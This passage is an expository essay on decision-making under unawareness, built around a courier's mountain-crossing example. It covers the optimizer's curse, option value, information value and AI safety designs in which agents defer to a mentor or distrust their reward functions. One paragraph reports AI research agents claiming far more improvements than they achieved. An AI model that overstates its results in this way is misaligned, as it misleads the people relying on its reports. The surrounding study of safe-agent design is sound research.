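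The same thing can happen to the courier when only one value is uncertain. Suppose the true *v* is 0, and her guess is equally likely to be 5 or −5. At a *q* of 0.3, the true value of crossing is 5.6, slightly less than that of the road.

| Her guess for *v* | Apparent score of crossing | Choice | What she expects | What the choice is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | Cross | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| −5 | 4.4 | Road | 6 | 6 |

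Her guesses are unbiased, but she crosses only when her guess is too high, so crossing is worth less than she expected. She is never disappointed when she takes the road, because she already knows its value. Newly recognised outcomes are especially prone to this disappointment, since the errors in their values are likely to be the largest in the table.

Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the simulated figures in their article, but the general pattern did not change. The expected disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart.

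Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with the agent's prior beliefs. If both follow bell curves, the corrected value is a weighted average of the estimate and the mean for comparable cases, and a noisier estimate gets less weight. Suppose slippery crossings elsewhere have averaged −5 and vary about as much as the courier's guesses do. A guess of 5 then becomes 0, crossing scores 5.6, and she takes the road. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar article published in 2007, notes that both articles use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the options themselves to help estimate how widely true values vary. The courier has one new outcome and can compare it only with accidents on other routes, so she would have to judge which of those are comparable.

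*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of AI research agents that worked without such a correction. The agents ran experiments and chose the next ones based on their own judgments of the results. On one benchmark, the speedrun, rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most configuration changes did. The agents claimed improvements several times more often than they made them, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60 per cent) built on a gain that was not real.

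### The value of deciding later

A small expected loss can still include a small chance of a disaster. Economists' method for calculating the value of avoiding an irreversible step goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it for a tract of land that the owner can develop now, in a second period or never. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn the land's second-period value only when that period begins.

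Suppose developed land will then be worth 6, and preserved land will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances. If the owner replaces the uncertain figure by its average, preserved land is worth 5, and she expects to develop in the second period anyway. But if she has waited, she can keep the land wild when that is worth 10 and develop it when it is not, which gives her 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The *option value* of waiting is

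E[max(developed, preserved)] − max(E[developed], E[preserved]) = 8 − 6 = 2.

She should develop now only if that brings in at least 2 more during the first period than preserving the land would. Option value can't be negative, because the larger of two quantities is never below either of them, so its average is never below the average of either one. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, left out option value because they used the averages.

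Waiting has this value only if the owner learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. An OECD chapter also lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the owner can learn the effects of development only by developing some land, that argument for waiting fails.

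This calculation gives irreversible harm no special weight. It counts a fall only through *v*, so *v* has to include everything the fall would prevent. Earlier, the courier reached a *v* of −20 by supposing that one coated crossing in five ends in a fall worth −120 and the others are worth 5. If the −120 covered only her injuries, and the fall would also end a career worth another 500 to her, the fall is worth −620 and *v* should be −120 instead of −20. It is easy to leave out lost future choices when one thought of the outcome only ten minutes ago.

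### Paying to find out

Suppose a shepherd at the foot of the pass will answer one question truthfully, and that asking lowers the courier's payoff by 1. She asks whether the pass is open and coated. If he says yes, she takes the road. If he says no, the pass is either open and clean or blocked, and she crosses. Her expected score is

0.8q × 6 + 0.8(1 − q) × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7 − 3.2q.

With *v* at −20, crossing without asking scores 8 − 24*q*, which is lower than the score for asking when *q* is above 1/20.8, or about 0.05. The road scores 6, which is lower than the score for asking when *q* is below 1/3.2, or about 0.31. So she should ask when *q* is between about 0.05 and 0.31.

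| *q* | Cross | Long road | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 6 | 6.68 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 6 | 6.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 | 6.04 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 6 | 5.4 |

The formula for asking does not contain *v*, because she never crosses a coated pass if she asks. At a *q* of 0.3, she gets 6.04 whether *v* is 5 or −20. That is 0.76 less than she would get by crossing at once if *v* is 5, and 5.24 more if it is −20. She needs to know only that a coated crossing is worse than the road, which is much easier to judge than the value of *v*.

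Asking also has a small maximum regret. Whatever *q* is, she could ignore the answer and take whichever route is better at that *q*, so her regret is at most 1, the utility she loses by asking. The maximum regret was 22 for crossing and 2 for the road.

But this figure of 1 assumes that she responds to the answer as well as anyone who knew *q* could. When *q* is above 5/8, "no" so often means "blocked" that she should take the road after either answer. If she does not know *q* and crosses whenever she hears "no", the maximum of 1 still holds as long as *q* is at most 5/8, but she does worse above that. If *q* is 1, she scores 3.8, which is 2.2 less than she would score by taking the road, and this regret is slightly larger than the road's largest regret. Under minimax regret, she can rely on this plan if she can rule out values of *q* above about 0.94.

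### When asking does not help

There may be no shepherd to ask. The answer may also come too late, for instance if snow closes the pass while she waits and she loses the option she was trying to keep open. Or she may be able to find out about the coating only by walking on it, so she would learn nothing by waiting.

An inquiry can expose someone to the hazard it is meant to detect. Suppose the courier has to inspect the rock herself instead of asking the shepherd, and that on a coated pass she has a chance *p* of falling during the inspection. At a *q* of 0.2, the expected utility of asking is 0.36 higher than that of taking the road. A fall lowers her utility by 126, from 6 to −120, and she meets coated rock with probability 0.16. The inspection is therefore worthwhile only if 0.16 × 126 × *p* is below 0.36, which means *p* must be under 1.8 per cent. To judge whether it is worthwhile, she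 needs a value for a fall, which she would not have needed if she could have asked the shepherd.

When she inquires, she also learns only the answer to the question she asks. If she asks about coatings and gets a truthful "no", she knows no more than before about any hazard she has not thought of.

### Changing utilities halfway

A provisional utility is one the agent expects to revise, and revising it can lose her money. Suppose the courier holds a coach ticket for the long road. With *q* = 0.3 and *v* = 5, she scores the road at 6 and crossing at 6.8, so she pays 0.5 to exchange the ticket for a permit to cross. An hour later she looks at the drop below the ledge and lowers *v* to −20. Crossing now scores 0.8, so she pays another 0.5 to get her ticket back.

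She ends up where she started but with 1 less, whatever the pass is like. She prefers the ticket and the money to the ticket alone both before and after the change, so she cannot defend the result by saying that her standards have changed.

The second exchange may still have been right, because by the time she has the permit, she has already lost the first 0.5. From that point, exchanging back gives her 5.5, compared with 0.8 if she keeps the permit for the sake of consistency.

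The first exchange may have been reasonable too. Suppose her 5 was an average of a 5/6 chance that a coated crossing is worth 10 and a 1/6 chance that it is worth −20, and she expected to find out which before setting off. If it is 10, she crosses and gets 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. If it is −20, she exchanges back and gets 5. The exchange is therefore worth about 7.1 on average, compared with 6 for keeping the ticket. She takes the "sure loss" only if the crossing turns out to be worth −20. Someone who buys a permit and then hears that the pass is blocked also loses money, and nobody thinks her irrational for believing the news.

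To show that something is wrong with an agent's attitudes, a trader has to make her lose in every branch, including those where she never changes her mind. Let D be the event that she resets *v* to −20 by noon. She gives D a probability of 0.5, but now values crossing at 6.8 even assuming that D happens. In the morning, the trader offers her a contract for 0.3 that exchanges her ticket for a permit if D happens. She values the contract at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so she buys it.

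| | D does not happen | D happens |
|---|---|---|
| Morning payment | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Payment to exchange back | 0 | 0.3 |
| What she holds at the end | Coach ticket | Coach ticket |
| Total loss | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Here her attitudes are inconsistent, because she values crossing at 6.8 on the assumption that D happens, but knows she would score it at 0.8 if D did happen. If she trusts the judgement she will have at noon, she should use 0.8 now, much as Steele and Stefánsson's principle for preferences requires, and refuse the contract. If she expects D to come from a fit of vertigo, she can keep the 6.8, but she should buy the contract only if she can stop herself from exchanging back.

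A discovery like the residue does not fit this pattern, because before she saw it the courier had no values conditional on it that could conflict with her later ones. A trader who knew about coatings could have taken her money, but only as anyone can profit from knowing more than the other party. So a change in her values caused by discovery is not irrational merely because it loses her money.

But if she moves *v* from 5 to −20 and back again without learning anything, she can lose 1 on every round. She can protect herself by changing *v* only when she has learned or worked out something relevant to it, and by delaying trades that depend on *v* until she has decided on its value.

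### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an artificial agent designed to avoid harms that its designers cannot list. The agent is a *reinforcement learner*, which tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. It assigns probabilities to a very large set of *world-models*, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to its actions.

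At each step the agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Suppose the courier gives 0.6 to "no coating", 0.3 to "harmless coating" and 0.1 to "deadly coating". If β is 0.8, she considers only the first two and may cross. If β is 0.95, she has to include the deadly coating and takes the road. β determines how improbable a danger has to be before the agent ignores it.

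A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it can let a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, choose its next action. To decide when to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the value the mentor would achieve in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

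The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, w the probability that the agent initially gave to the true environment, and c a positive constant that depends on E. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action, throughout its existence, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

The proof pairs any true environment with a trap model, which matches it exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the probability of the trap model stays at *c* times that of the true one. If β is high enough, the trap model is always among those the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

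If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1, a β of 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 0.9, but a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing. Designers would not know *w* or *c*, so they could not calculate the β they needed. Cohen and Hutter reply that designers could in effect make *w* quite large by letting the mentor choose a long series of actions first.

The theorem also depends on these assumptions:

- The agent's set of models includes the true environment.
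- The set also includes the trap model for E, which Cohen and Hutter secure by requiring that a program within certain limits of time and memory could recognise E.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive amount.

The result covers failures that the designers did not foresee, because nobody has to write the recognising program or describe E. But the agent itself is never unaware in the sense that the courier was, because its set includes a model in which the coating is deadly. The design deals with the designers' unawareness by giving the agent a list of models that leaves nothing out, which is too long for any computer to work through. Cohen and Hutter call their agent intractable in general and hope for practical approximations.

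The guarantee does not distinguish good novelties from bad ones, and it covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor crosses coated rock once and survives, "crossing coated rock" has a precedent, and the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from doing it, so the mentor has to be careful as well as competent.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. In one example where the agent does better, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. They do not show how long any of this takes.

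### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose a simpler agent. Real rewards again lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it becomes confident that −L will not occur in familiar circumstances, but it can't be sure about new ones. Suppose L is 100 and a familiar act earns 0.9. A new act could earn at most 1, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of −100 is enough to make the agent prefer the familiar act. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's exploration.

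The paper proves that only a mentor can trigger a sufficiently simple event for the first time, where "simple" means that a short program could recognise the event. It also proves that total regret against the best mentor grows roughly like T^(2/3) over T steps, while the 2020 paper gave no rate of learning. It adds that the older agent's safety bound is looser because it gets worse as the environment becomes more complex.

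The mentor is still in charge much of the time. At step *t*, the chance of starting a random spell under the mentor is t^(−1/3), and each spell lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the mentor is in charge about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. Also, nobody could run the agent exactly as defined, because it is a variant of AIXI, an ideal learner that no computer can implement.

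### Asking only when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why such designs need a mentor. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't guarantee a good result by exploring, because the first action it tries may lock in the low reward, or by holding back, because it may miss the high one.

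They also criticise a common measure of success, which compares the agent with a reference policy starting from wherever the agent has ended up. By that measure, an agent in Hell is doing as well as possible. They count the 2020 agent's performance guarantee as an example. Ebtekar and Cohen's regret also compares the agent with the mentor after the same history, so a courier lying below the ledge would match any mentor who was lying there too. In both designs, the safety theorem therefore has to provide the protection against falls.

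Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each one's actions determine what happens to it next. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has met before, and the mentor shows it what to do. They prove that both the total regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent's average regret per step shrinks and it asks for help less and less often.

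The proof assumes *local generalisation*, which means that what the agent has learned in one state carries over to similar states, less reliably the more they differ. This works for the courier if the residue looks strange to her, but if it looks like dust she has often walked over, she will not ask. The guarantee also weakens quickly as more characteristics matter. With *n* dimensions of similarity, the regret bound over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, over a million steps that allows an average loss per step of about 0.03 with one dimension and 0.53 with ten.

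### The forgotten lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should be pessimistic and distrust its own utilities when it meets something its designer never considered. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target, expecting it to meet grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot then comes to lava, which she forgot, so the value her function gives lava is arbitrary. If the robot takes the function literally, it may drive into the lava.

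They treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a given function if it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(k × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour there),

where *k* measures how good she is at writing reward functions. The robot works backwards from this by Bayes' rule. There was no lava in that environment, so a function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour. The robot therefore can't tell which of them she meant, and learns that it does not know the value of lava.

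The courier could read her own table this way. Her utilities of 10, 6 and 0 served her well on uncoated passes, where she would have made the same choices whether *v* was 8 or −20. Her past success is therefore no evidence for either value, or for any figure she gets by extending the old table. From this she can tell which of her values to doubt, but it doesn't narrow the range she would have considered for *v* anyway.

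The robot accounts for its uncertainty by sampling several plausible reward functions and planning for the worst of them. The plan it chooses can depend on where each function's zero is set. If the robot measures reward relative to one action, it will take that action unless another is better under every sampled function. For the courier, measuring relative to the road would amount to Bewley's rule with the road as the status quo. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results from one based on the behaviour they would have seen in Alice's intended environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible functions.

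"Inverse Reward Design" reports experiments in which robots moved around a grid. The designer, Alice, planned for a map that was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Robots that treated the reward function as evidence of what Alice wanted entered lava less often than those that took it literally. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

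These were small worlds with reward functions that added up weighted features, and the robot had to be able to represent something close to Alice's true function. Planning for the worst also keeps the robot away from unforeseen good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask its designer questions. Asking works for lava because Alice knows what she thinks of it as soon as somebody mentions it. If the courier's employer has never considered slippery rock either, her answer will be another provisional utility.
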